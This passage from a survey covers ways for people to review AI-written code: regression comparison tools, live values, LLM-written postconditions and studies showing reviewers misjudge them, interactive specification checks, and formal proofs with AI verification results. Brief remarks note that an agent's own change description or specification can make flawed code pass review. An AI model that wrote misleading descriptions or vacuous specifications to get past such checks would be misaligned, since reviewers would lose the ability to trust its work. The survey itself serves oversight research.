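For changes other than refactoring, *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that tries to separate intended differences in behaviour from unintended ones. For each pull request, a language model writes up to 40 short test programs that use the changed functions. Testora runs them on both versions of the code and repeats any run whose results differ, to discard differences caused by chance. It then shortens the test program as far as it can without losing the difference. Finally, it uses a model to assess, given the pull request's description, whether the difference is important, arises from legitimate input and matches what the developer wanted.

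Testora found differences in behaviour in 100 of 525 pull requests to four popular Python projects. Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand and found that 139 were intended, so a reviewer shown every difference would mostly see false alarms. Testora recognised 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of those it flagged were unintended. These rates imply that it caught 15 of the 25 unintended differences and wrongly flagged 11 of the 139 intended ones. It used a small model that is now well out of date.

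Across all its trials, Testora found 19 bugs that developers had merged without noticing. One was in SciPy, a library for scientific computing. The developer described the pull request as adding support for another kind of array, but it changed a function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Another SciPy change altered only the last few digits of a result, and Testora accepted it because the developer had described it as improving precision.

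This method depends on the description, which the agent may have written. If the agent had written "midpoints now round down" instead of "same result", Testora would probably accept the change from −1 to −2, even if the map software needs the old rounding.

Reviewers can judge some differences much faster than others. Becker and colleagues note that an engineer can quickly say whether a condition should have changed from true to false, but takes far longer to judge whether items in a large data structure should have been reordered. Their system therefore prioritises differences that are easy to dismiss, so it can report more false alarms without wasting much of reviewers' time.

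### Watching the values inside a run

A changed result does not show what caused the change, so a reviewer may also want to see the values that led to it. Live programming is an early way to show them. The editor displays each variable's value beside the code and updates it after every edit. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people judge AI suggestions. Seventeen participants, mostly students, did two tasks with five suggested programs for each. Eight had live values, and the other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

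One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the suggestions handled ties correctly. Three people without live values submitted a wrong program and believed it was right, which is over-reliance on the AI. The other task used a table of data about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before they worked out which suggestions to trust, which Ferdowsi and colleagues call under-reliance. Nobody with live values failed in either way, but the difference was not statistically significant for either task (p = 0.206).

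The recordings better show why live values might help. Five of the eight people with live values noticed the problem with ties when they saw two pairs of letters with the same count. One person without them chose a suggestion partly because of a comment in the code that wrongly described it as resolving ties alphabetically. In the task with the table, people with live values spent about 14% of their time in the suggestions panel, compared with 30% for the others. But live values come from one input at a time, so nobody would have seen the bug with a text that had no ties.

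### Comparing several patches side by side

Live programming shows one version of a program at a time. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) saw how awkward it is to compare several versions without help. They gave six developers five patches for each of two bugs. All the patches passed the tests, but only one in each set was correct. The developers compared patches by putting files side by side and switching back and forth. They fixed no more bugs than six others who knew only which line was faulty, and were no faster.

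Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, built a tool called iFix for this problem. Their main example is an overflow, like the one the midpoint change was meant to fix. A statistics function multiplies the sizes of two samples, both 1,500, and then multiplies the product by 3,001. The result, about 6.75 billion, overflows and becomes negative, so the function gets "not a number" when it takes the square root. A repair tool produced 33 plausible patches. The correct one stores the first product in a type with a much larger range, while many of the others change the formula.

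iFix builds its comparison as follows:

1. It runs the failing test and records the chain of function calls that leads to the faulty line.
2. It finds the variables computed from that line's result, then the variables computed from those, and follows them back through the functions in the chain.
3. It adds code that logs these variables and the expressions that use them, then runs the test on the original program and on each patched version.
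4. It matches logged values by their place in the code. If a line runs many times in a loop, iFix numbers the repetitions and shows the first one where a patch departs from the original.
5. It displays a table for each function, with a row for each value and a column for each version. Colours mark the values that differ.

In the example, the table shows a negative number for the original program and a positive one for every patch, which leads the reader to the overflow. iFix also groups patches with similar text and starts with at most five representatives.

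Wang and colleagues tested iFix with 28 programmers, 20 of them students. Each programmer had up to 20 minutes per bug to work on three bugs, using iFix for one, an earlier tool called InPaFer for another and only the list of patches for the third. They could also use an ordinary debugger throughout.

| Method | Found the correct patch | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| List of patches | 20 of 28 | 11.75 minutes |
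| InPaFer | 26 of 28 | 11.13 minutes |
| iFix | 28 of 28 | 7.51 minutes |

iFix raised the success rate by 40% (from 71% to 100%) and cut the time by 36% compared with the list alone. Compared with InPaFer, it raised the success rate by 8% and cut the time by 33%. That gap in success was two people and could easily be chance, but the difference in time was significant.

A correct patch was always among the candidates, so the study did not test whether people would notice if every patch was wrong. Twenty-one participants said they felt confident with iFix, compared with only seven with the list. That confidence was justified here, but it might not be if all the candidates were bad. iFix also groups the patches, which may explain part of the improvement. Because iFix takes its values from the failing test, it cannot distinguish patches that differ only on other inputs. For the midpoint change,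 a test with two large numbers would produce a convincing table with no sign of the rounding problem.

### Filtering patches with questions

InPaFer, described in *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues, 2021), uses the same kind of information to give the developer statements to confirm or reject. Each statement is true of some patches and false of others, and can be about which function needs to change, whether a certain line should run, or what value a variable should have. If the developer answers that line 321 should not run, InPaFer removes every patch that makes it run.

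With simulated answers to its questions that were always right, InPaFer removed all the wrong patches for 42 of 88 bugs, with a median of 2.2 questions. It had no useful question for 21 bugs. Liang and colleagues examined a sample of the bugs that still had wrong patches and found that the remaining patches behaved identically on the failing test.

They also tested InPaFer with 30 students, who worked on four bugs. Two of the bugs had no correct patch among the candidates, and the students did not know which. Out of 40 attempts with each method, the students succeeded in 24 without patches, 28 with a list of patches and 39 with InPaFer. For the two bugs with only wrong patches, they succeeded in 15, 13 and 19 of 20 attempts respectively. Several students said that answering InPaFer's questions helped them understand the bug, and they could then write their own fix.

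InPaFer did less well in the study by Wang and colleagues, partly because their patches came from a newer repair tool and were harder to tell apart. After participants had answered every question, an average of 8.5 patches per bug remained. Both studies asked people to find a fix, often by choosing among many patches. A reviewer usually has to accept or reject a single proposed change, and neither study measured how often people making that decision caught bad changes or wrongly rejected good ones. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) describes a tool by Kanda and colleagues that shows reviewers differences in execution beside the diff. They demonstrated it on one bug and did not measure whether it helped.

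Developers may not welcome so many questions. For *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues surveyed 103 software practitioners about automated patches. Most (72%) would review no more than five patches before losing trust or interest, and 71 of the 103 wanted little interaction with the tool. While 93% said extra tests would increase their trust, 59% said this about answering a tool's questions. Wang and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that 69% wanted information such as runtime values, but that figure refers to logical constraints produced by the repair tool.

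The survey also found that 71% would trust a patch more if they knew what share of the possible inputs had been tested. The midpoint example shows how that share could mislead them. Testing every non-negative pair would cover a much larger share of the inputs than 20 draws from the full range, but only the 20 draws would be likely to reveal the bug.

### Where comparisons break down

Some programs give different results each time they run because they use random numbers, the clock or several processes at once. A reviewer comparing two versions could mistake these differences for effects of the code change. Repeating a run, as Testora does, removes many of these false differences, but it can also hide a real bug that appears only occasionally, such as one that depends on which of two processes finishes first. Testers can make the results more consistent by giving both versions the same random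 numbers and the same simulated time.

Programs also do things besides returning a result, such as deleting a file or charging a customer's card. If a comparison of the old and new versions records only their output, it won't show that the new version charges the card twice. Running both versions on the real payment system would also charge the customer twice, so testers usually replace such systems with stand-ins called mocks. Becker and colleagues found that language models often wrote mocks incorrectly, which made tests fail even when nothing was wrong with the change.

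A comparison can also find more differences than anyone can read. Suppose the generator draws `lo` and `hi` from the entire 32-bit range, with `lo` ≤ `hi`, on a machine where overflow wraps round. About five in eight pairs give different results:

| Cause | Share of all pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The old sum overflows | 1/4 | The problem that the agent meant to fix |
| The new subtraction overflows | 1/4 | A new bug |
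| The two lines round differently | 1/8 | A broken promise of "same result" |

A thousand draws would produce about 625 differences. A reviewer who looked at a few and recognised the intended fix might approve the rest without checking them. Showing one example of each cause would be much more useful, but the tool would have to group the differences correctly, and the two kinds of overflow produce very similar wrong results.

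Finally, a bug may depend on an input that nobody tries. If *n* independent draws reveal no difference, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of the inputs in that range would reveal one. For 2,000 draws, that limit is 0.15%, which is still millions of 32-bit values. If only one 32-bit value triggers a bug, 2,000 draws have about a one in two million chance of finding it. Many fuzzers favour inputs that reach new parts of the code, but this would not help with the midpoint change, because every pair of numbers runs the same single line. Covering every input requires a different method, such as a solver that analyses all of them at once.

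## Assertions and specifications that the reviewer reads in place of the code

Tests and behaviour comparisons cover only the inputs that someone tries. A specification, a precise statement of what code must do, can cover every input in a line or two. Some researchers therefore propose that people read a short specification instead of most AI-written code and have a machine check whether the code meets it. The agent will usually write the specification too, so the reviewer still has to notice when it is wrong.

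### The proposal

Programmers can write part of a specification into the program as assertions. Besides preconditions, these can state postconditions, which must hold after a piece of code has run. The midpoint line could have one of each:

```
assert(lo <= hi);
mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
assert(lo <= mid && mid <= hi);
```

A reviewer can judge whether a midpoint should lie between `lo` and `hi` without working out how the middle line computes it.

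Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that specifications like these are the best way to make AI-written code reliable, because ordinary requests are ambiguous. If a user asks a language model to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it will typically return 1, 2, 3, 4, but a user who wanted to drop every repeated number would expect 1, 3, 4. A postcondition can remove this ambiguity by requiring the result to contain exactly the numbers that occur once in the original list.

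Lahiri proposes several kinds of specification that take different amounts of effort. Tests take the least, followed by assertions and then by fuller statements in languages designed for proof, such as Dafny. The most detailed specifications contain enough for a program to generate the code from them. A system called 3DGen has done this for 20 network formats, using AI agents to turn the written standards into formal descriptions. A machine can check an assertion on test inputs or every time the program runs, and it can sometimes prove that the assertion holds for all inputs.

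None of these checks can show that the specification is what the user wanted. Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can decide this and calls validating specifications the central bottleneck.

### Specifications that are true but too weak

A postcondition is correct if it holds for every permitted input together with its right output, so it never rejects working code. Lahiri calls this soundness. A postcondition is complete if it also rejects every wrong output. The condition `true` is correct for any program but useless, because it rejects nothing.

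The midpoint postcondition `lo <= mid && mid <= hi` is correct but incomplete. For −3 and 0, it accepts both −1 and −2, since both lie between the two inputs. The reviewer could approve it, and a machine could confirm it on this input, without anyone noticing that the change altered the rounding. This assertion is strong enough to tell the two versions apart:

```
assert(mid == ((long long)lo + hi) / 2);
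```

The type `long long` has room for the full sum, so overflow cannot spoil the check. On a machine where overflow wraps round, the two postconditions give these verdicts:

| Line and inputs | Result | `lo <= mid && mid <= hi` | Exact assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 | −397,483,648 | Rejects | Rejects |
| New, −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 | −2,147,483,648 | Rejects | Rejects |
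| Old, −3 and 0 | −1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| New, −3 and 0 | −2 | Accepts | Rejects |

The weak postcondition is still useful because it catches both overflows. The exact postcondition also tests the agent's claim of "same result", but it is correct only if the program needs the old rounding. In map software that is supposed to round down, it would reject the right answer. It is also nearly a copy of the old line. A very strong specification often repeats the computation, so the reviewer has about as much to read as before.

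Researchers can measure completeness with mutants, as they do for tests. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, define the score of a correct postcondition as:

completeness score = mutants that violate it on at least one test input / all mutants

Suppose the midpoint should round towards zero, as the old line does, and the test inputs are 0 and 10, 2 and 3, and −3 and 0. Of five mutants, one always returns `lo`, one always rounds down, one always rounds up, and the other two compute `lo + (hi - lo) * 2` and `lo - (hi - lo) / 2`. The weak postcondition rejects only the last two, whose results sometimes fall outside the range, so it scores 40%. The exact assertion rejects all five. The score depends on the test inputs as well as the mutants. Without the pair −3 and 0, the mutant that rounds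 down would pass every test and nobody would count it as a mutant.

### What language models write

Endres and colleagues asked language models to write postconditions for 164 small Python problems described in English. To get realistic buggy code, they had GPT-3.5 solve each problem 200 times and kept the solutions that failed the tests. They got more by asking it to make mistakes on purpose.

| What they asked GPT-4 for | Correct postconditions | Mutants rejected by an average correct one |
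|---|---|---|
| All of the intended behaviour | 63% | 85% |
| One aspect of the behaviour | 77% | 52% |

The model was more often right when it wrote simpler postconditions, but these caught fewer bugs. The researchers sorted 900 of the simpler ones into categories. The most common category checked only the return value's type, such as whether it was an integer, and rejected 27% of the mutants. Numerical bounds, like `lo <= mid && mid <= hi`, rejected 34%, and numerical equalities, like the exact midpoint assertion, rejected 89%.

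Endres and colleagues also tried the models on 525 real bugs from Java projects. For 64 (12%), a model wrote at least one postcondition that passed every test on the repaired code and failed a test on the faulty code. These tests included ones developers had written to expose the bug, so in practice a team would also need an input that triggers the bug. The models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

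### Can programmers tell right assertions from wrong ones?

Reviewers have to reject any wrong postconditions that models write. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can. Endres is one of the researchers, so the test does not come from opponents of the idea.

Eighty-six Python programmers took part, two thirds of them professional developers. The study used 26 of the functions that Endres and colleagues had used, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition written by a model. Each participant judged ten postconditions. For each one, they saw the function and its description, assumed that the function was right, then judged whether the postcondition was correct and how completely it captured the behaviour, and rated their confidence.

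The researchers also varied the English comment that explained the postcondition:

- An exact comment was equivalent to the postcondition.
- An over-specified comment added a requirement that the postcondition did not contain.
- An under-specified comment left out a requirement.
- An incorrect comment did both.
- Some postconditions had no comment.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not they had judged correctly. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect postconditions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Programming experience, knowledge of Python and experience with assertions did not predict accuracy.

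The catch rate here is 49.0% and the false rejection rate is 26.1%, which gives:

d′ = z(0.490) − z(0.261) = −0.03 + 0.64 ≈ 0.62

At this sensitivity, someone who favoured neither answer would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The participants, however, leaned towards accepting. The d′ is only a rough summary because it comes from pooled rates, which can hide differences between people and between functions.

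A postcondition that passes such a review is only slightly more trustworthy than an unreviewed one. In the earlier study, GPT-4 got 23% of its simpler postconditions wrong. If reviewers with the rates above checked 1,000 of these, they would accept about 117 of the 230 wrong ones and 569 of the 770 right ones. About 17% of the accepted postconditions would still be wrong, and nearly two thirds of the rejected ones would be right.

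Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments brought no significant improvement over having none. Under-specified comments were the most worrying. Participants judged 54.3% of postconditions correctly with an under-specified comment and 62.7% with no comment, yet their average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The drop in accuracy was significant only in comparison with exact comments (p = 0.037), and it would not remain significant after the usual correction for comparing several kinds of comment. The rise in confidence is better supported (p = 0.005). A loose English sentence is easy to agree with, so participants may have judged the sentence rather than the code beneath it.

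Participants were not asked to find bugs in the functions themselves, so the study does not show whether people judge specifications better or worse than they judge code. The functions were also small and self-contained. In a larger system, a reviewer would have more to understand before judging a postcondition, although they might know its purpose better.

### Why the errors are easy to miss

One of the 26 functions, `has_close_elements`, reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Kaufman and colleagues use it to show how a postcondition can go wrong. With the variables renamed, a model's postcondition was:

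```
assert not result or any(abs(a - b) < threshold
                         for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

If the function returns "true", the assertion requires the list to contain two unequal numbers whose difference is below the threshold. This is a mistake. For the list 1.0, 1.0 and a threshold of 0.5, "true" is correct because the two entries differ by 0, but the assertion rejects it because `a != b` excludes equal values. The model should have excluded only comparisons of an entry with itself.

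The postcondition also has a completeness error, because it checks nothing when the function answers "false". A function that always answered "false" would satisfy it for every list. This version has neither error:

```
assert result == any(abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold
                     for i in range(len(numbers)) for j in range(i))
```

It compares each entry with the entries before it and requires the function's answer to match in both directions. Like the exact midpoint assertion, it is practically a second implementation.

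Only 17.6% of participants who saw an incorrect postcondition for this function rejected it. To find out why people miss such errors, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud while they judged postconditions for five functions. They chose the three functions with the largest gaps between accuracy on the correct and incorrect versions, and the two with the smallest. The rates from the main experiment imply these values of d′:

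| Function | Rejected the incorrect version | Rejected the correct version | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10.0% | 7.7% | 0.1 |
| `match_parens` | 82.4% | 81.8% | 0.0 |
| `has_close_elements` | 17.6% | 23.1% | −0.2 |
| `any_int` | 75.0% | 17.6% | 1.6 |
| `choose_num` | 60.0% | 38.9% | 0.5 |

Only a dozen or so people judged each version, so the individual figures are rough. Still, participants accepted nearly everything for `common` and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`. For these functions, their verdicts seem to have depended on how the postcondition looked and hardly at all on whether it was correct.

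Most of the ten developers began with the English description and then looked for each of its requirements in the postcondition. This works well for finding missing requirements. For `any_int`, one developer quickly noticed that the incorrect postcondition never checked that the inputs were integers. But the method works badly when every requirement seems to be present and one is subtly wrong, as in `has_close_elements`, where the condition `a != b` looks like a natural translation of "two numbers".

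The function `common` returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without repeats. Its postcondition is wrong, although it appears to cover everything because it mentions sorting, membership of both lists and a count of one. It counts repeats in the result instead of removing them from the first list. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right result is `[1]`, but the postcondition requires `[1, 1]`. A reviewer who tried a list with a repeated number would find the error.

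Developers rarely searched for a failing example unless they were already suspicious. They used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed a judgement they had reached some other way. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, compared with 4 of the other 38.

Participants in the main experiment were not much better at recognising weak postconditions. Their completeness ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the mutant-based score, though Kaufman and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that developers understand completeness intuitively. A reviewer who judges completeness this poorly could easily approve `lo <= mid && mid <= hi` as a full description of the midpoint.

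### Training and formal notation

Python assertions resemble ordinary code, but specifications about the order of events, such as "the door stays locked until the train stops", often use temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students who had taken lessons in temporal logic and researchers who had used it. The students worked in an extension of Alloy, a language for describing systems and searching for cases that break their rules.

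| Group | Wrong when translating logic into English | Wrong when translating English into logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year | 24% | 47% |

These results partly support the proposal, since the agent does the harder work of writing the specification and the reviewer only has to read it. But the formulas were very short, and the reading errors were systematic. "Red until green" requires green to come on eventually, yet half of the 57 students gave translations that allowed red to stay on for ever.

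Specifications are difficult to write even for simple requirements. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports on students' attempts to express requirements in Alloy. For each requirement, the students wrote an average of 137 wrong specifications, all with different meanings. The requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues" led to 312, partly because the sentence is ambiguous.

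Reviewers also need to know whether a specification guarantees what they want, which is harder than knowing what it means. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a game of capture the flag and a specification for a robot team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time, while random guessing would have given 33%.

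People did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped checking once they had imagined one winning plan. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Replacing the formulas with English text or a decision tree made no detectable difference, which fits the finding that comments did not help people judge Python assertions.

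Training may help less than one would hope. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback on the answers. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither form made a significant difference compared with no active learning. Knowing the notation did not ensure that students understood its consequences in an earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues describe. The students, who were learning a specification language called Z, correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols, but only 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations.

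### Replacing the reading with easier questions

A machine can help people find weaknesses in a specification. Lahiri describes a method that needs only a few tests and no program. It takes a test with a known correct output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version. For the midpoint of −3 and 0, it could change the correct output from −1 to −2. The weak postcondition accepts both outputs, so the method would flag it as incomplete.

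This method has caught errors that people missed. Expert reviewers had labelled one specification "strong". It was for finding the elements that two lists share, and it required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. The automated check showed that an empty result always satisfies this, even when the lists share elements. The correct postcondition for `common` in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues has the same weakness. Across the collection, the method found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones. It still depends on someone knowing the right outputs, and on altering those outputs in ways that resemble real mistakes.

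Another answer is to ask people about particular cases. TiCoder, the system that has users approve or reject tests, already works this way, and Lahiri cites its results as evidence for the wider proposal. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), apply the idea to specifications with a tool called PICK:

1. The user describes what they want, and a language model proposes several formal versions, usually about four.
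2. PICK removes duplicates that mean the same thing, then computes examples that some versions accept and others reject.
3. The user accepts or rejects each example, or answers "unsure".
4. A version drops out after two answers count against it. PICK selects the last one remaining if at least one accepted example supports it.

In one run, a user wanted a pattern that recognises Unix file paths. They accepted `/a/a`, `../a/` and `/a` and rejected `//`, which eliminated three of the four candidates. The user never had to read the patterns. If the midpoint candidates included both kinds of rounding, a user following PICK's approach would answer a question such as whether −1 is an acceptable midpoint of −3 and 0.

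Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on text patterns, access-control rules and temporal logic. On the first two, users were significantly more accurate with PICK than when they inspected the candidates directly. On temporal logic, PICK enabled novices to match people with training. This is the most encouraging evidence for specifications, because PICK changes the task that people did so badly in the other studies.

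People also make mistakes about concrete examples. In early trials, one answer against a candidate was enough to eliminate it, and many participants ended up with no candidates. This happened less often after the threshold was raised to two. Ending with none can be a useful warning that the model misunderstood the request or that the user has not decided what they want. But if all the candidates contain the same mistake, the examples that distinguish them may never reveal it. PICK also needs a language in which a computer can always work out how two specifications differ. No general method can do this for arbitrary statements about programs, though solvers can handle many practical cases.

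Other tools use similar questions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which users label possible sequences of events. Each label eliminates every conflicting formula from a pool that can contain millions. The tool in *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) asks users to classify scenarios, then uses Alloy's analyser to reject model-written designs that conflict with their answers.

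A tool can also remove false assertions about the code before anyone sees them. *Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein et al., 2026) describes a system in which a model writes a C program together with assertions about it. A model checker then tries to verify each assertion by searching the program's possible executions for a violation. The user sees only the assertions that passed, translated into English comments, with a note of any unproved assumptions. In a user study with 400 completed tasks, these comments improved people's understanding of the code.

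Viverra's comments may help more than those in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues because readers don't have to work out whether the assertion matches the code, though they still have to decide whether it matters. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a sorting program should report how many swaps it made. The model turned this requirement into an assertion that two variables are equal, placed just after a line that copies one into the other, so it would hold even if the count were wrong. Another assertion requires the final list to be in order, which would also be true if the program had replaced every number with zero. The model checker also limits how many times each loop runs, so a verified comment does not cover longer runs.

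## Formal proofs delivered with the change

A specification helps a reviewer only if the code meets it. Tests can reveal cases where the code fails to meet it, but a formal proof can show that there are none. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. If an agent delivers such a proof with its change, the reviewer doesn't need to follow the proof or trust the agent, but does need to read the statement it proves and know what the proof assumes.

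### From code to a proof

The starting point is the code together with its precondition and postcondition. For the midpoint change, these could be:

```
requires 0 <= lo && lo <= hi
    mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
ensures  mid == floor((lo + hi) / 2)
```

The word `requires` marks the precondition and `ensures` marks the postcondition. The function `floor` rounds down, and the arithmetic in the postcondition is exact, so it cannot overflow.

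A tool then derives verification conditions, which are logical statements that together guarantee that the code meets its specification. It adds a condition for each operation that could go wrong. It gets another by replacing `mid` in the postcondition with the expression that the code assigns to it. The midpoint line has three:

| Verification condition | Why it holds when 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` |
|---|---|
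| `hi - lo` does not overflow. | The difference lies between 0 and `hi`. |
| Adding half the difference to `lo` does not overflow. | The sum lies between `lo` and `hi`. |
| The result equals ⌊(`lo` + `hi`) / 2⌋. | The difference is not negative, so C rounds its half down. Since `lo` is a whole number, `lo` + ⌊(`hi` − `lo`) / 2⌋ = ⌊`lo` + (`hi` − `lo`) / 2⌋ = ⌊(`lo` + `hi`) / 2⌋. |

An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist, can check these conditions automatically. For each condition, the tool uses the solver to search for values of `lo` and `hi` that satisfy the precondition but break the condition. Any such pair is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist, the condition holds for every permitted pair, which would take centuries to establish by testing. If the solver runs out of time, the tool rejects the code even though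 it may be correct.

Where the proof fails depends on which part of the precondition is missing. Without 0 ≤ `lo`, the first condition fails when `lo` is −2,000,000,000 and `hi` is 2,000,000,000, because their difference overflows. Without `lo` ≤ `hi`, the third condition fails when `lo` is 3 and `hi` is 0, because C rounds half the difference up.

The pair −3 and 0 breaks none of the three conditions. The new result, −2, is −1.5 rounded down, as the postcondition requires. The specification doesn't mention the old line. If the precondition allowed small negative numbers, the change would still have a valid proof, even in a program that needs the old result of −1.

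If the midpoint calculation is in its own function, the tool also has to prove 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` at every call to that function. A reviewer no longer has to search for a caller that might pass a negative number, because verification would fail there. This works only for callers that are part of the verified code.

Loops need more help, because a solver can't follow an unlimited number of repetitions one by one. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* and should return *n*(*n* + 1) / 2. It keeps a counter *i* and a running sum *s*. The author supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before and after every repetition, which here is *s* = *i*(*i* + 1) / 2. The tool checks three things:

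1. The invariant is true at the start, when *i* and *s* are both 0.
2. Each repetition preserves it. Adding *i* + 1 to *i*(*i* + 1) / 2 gives (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2) / 2, the same formula for the next value of *i*.
3. When the loop ends, *i* equals *n*, so the invariant gives the required result.

Finding invariants is much of the skilled work in verification, and an agent can do it. The reviewer doesn't have to read them, because the verification tool rejects any invariant that is false or too weak to prove the postcondition.

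### Proof-carrying code

The idea of accepting code from a stranger because a proof comes with it is about 30 years old. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula described how a computer could safely run a program from an untrusted source:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which says what programs may do and how to derive verification conditions from them.
2. The producer writes a program and proves its verification conditions.
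3. The producer sends the program and the proof together.
4. The recipient derives the conditions again from the program it received, and a small checker decides whether the proof establishes them.
5. If so, the recipient runs the program. If not, it rejects it.

The fourth step prevents a producer from attaching a valid proof of something else. The recipient doesn't need a cryptographic signature or an outside authority, because it doesn't matter who wrote the program or the proof. This suits AI-written code, because a reviewer can't easily judge an AI's skill or intentions. Checking a proof is also quick and mechanical, even though finding one can be very hard.

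Necula tried the method on assembly-language extensions to ML programs and on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to select network traffic. The proofs established safety, for example that a program does not touch memory that belongs to others, but not that a filter selected the right packets. A similar policy against overflow would reject the midpoint change if the values could be map coordinates, but it would not detect the change in rounding.

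People can write a safety policy once and apply it to every program, whereas a full specification has to be written anew for each change. If the agent also writes the specification, the recipient no longer decides what must be proved, and the proof protects them only as far as they understand that specification.

### What AI systems can prove

Most recent research uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a language with built-in specifications and an SMT solver to check them. Verus does the same for Rust programs. Lean is a language for both programs and mathematics. Its user constructs a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

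Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave ready-made language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, and GPT-5 did best in Verus and Lean. Breen and colleagues built a system that returns the verifier's errors to the model and lets it retry up to 20 times. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, tested coding agents on 43 Lean projects that are based on real software and have many interdependent parts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, report results for Rust programs from their own pipeline, VCG, in which the AI also writes the specification.

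| Source | What the AI had to supply | System or model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Code and proof for a given specification | Ready-made models, 2025 | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27% |
| Breen and colleagues | Missing proof hints in Dafny programs | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |
| | | AxDafny with GPT-5.5 | 88.9% |
| | Code and proof for 250 competition problems in Dafny | AxDafny | 56.4% |
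| | | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 11.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | All the code and proofs for a Lean project | GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 of 43 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 |
| Vempaty and colleagues | Specification, code and proof for Rust problems | VCG with Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 5.5% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | 1.9% |

The rows differ in difficulty and number of attempts, so they don't rank the models fairly, but they suggest that the AI succeeds less often when it has to supply more itself. Leading developers have since released stronger models, which would probably do better. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were far behind in the spring. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven such models produced no verified Dafny programs from plain descriptions of 11 problems, though Gemma 4-31B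 reached 54.55%.

In the Lean projects, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues counted only complete projects because one unproved specification can hide a bug. The unproved specifications often depended on facts about the whole project, which agents had to prove through a chain of intermediate results. Agents had only 90 minutes per project, and the slower ones were still writing proofs when time ran out.

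A verified program can also be useless in practice. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified competition programs on the original tests, and only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The programs met their specifications, but the specifications didn't include speed requirements, and slow algorithms are often easier to verify.

Some systems already deliver proofs with an agent's code. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes one that lets a general coding agent revise a proof until the checker accepts it. The system proved every lemma (intermediate result) that the researchers targeted in four collections, without help from a human expert. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software and its proofs using SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. These projects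 were set up for proof from the start, whereas an agent that edits one line of an ordinary C program usually has no specifications of the surrounding code to build on.

### How outsiders checked an AI-written proof

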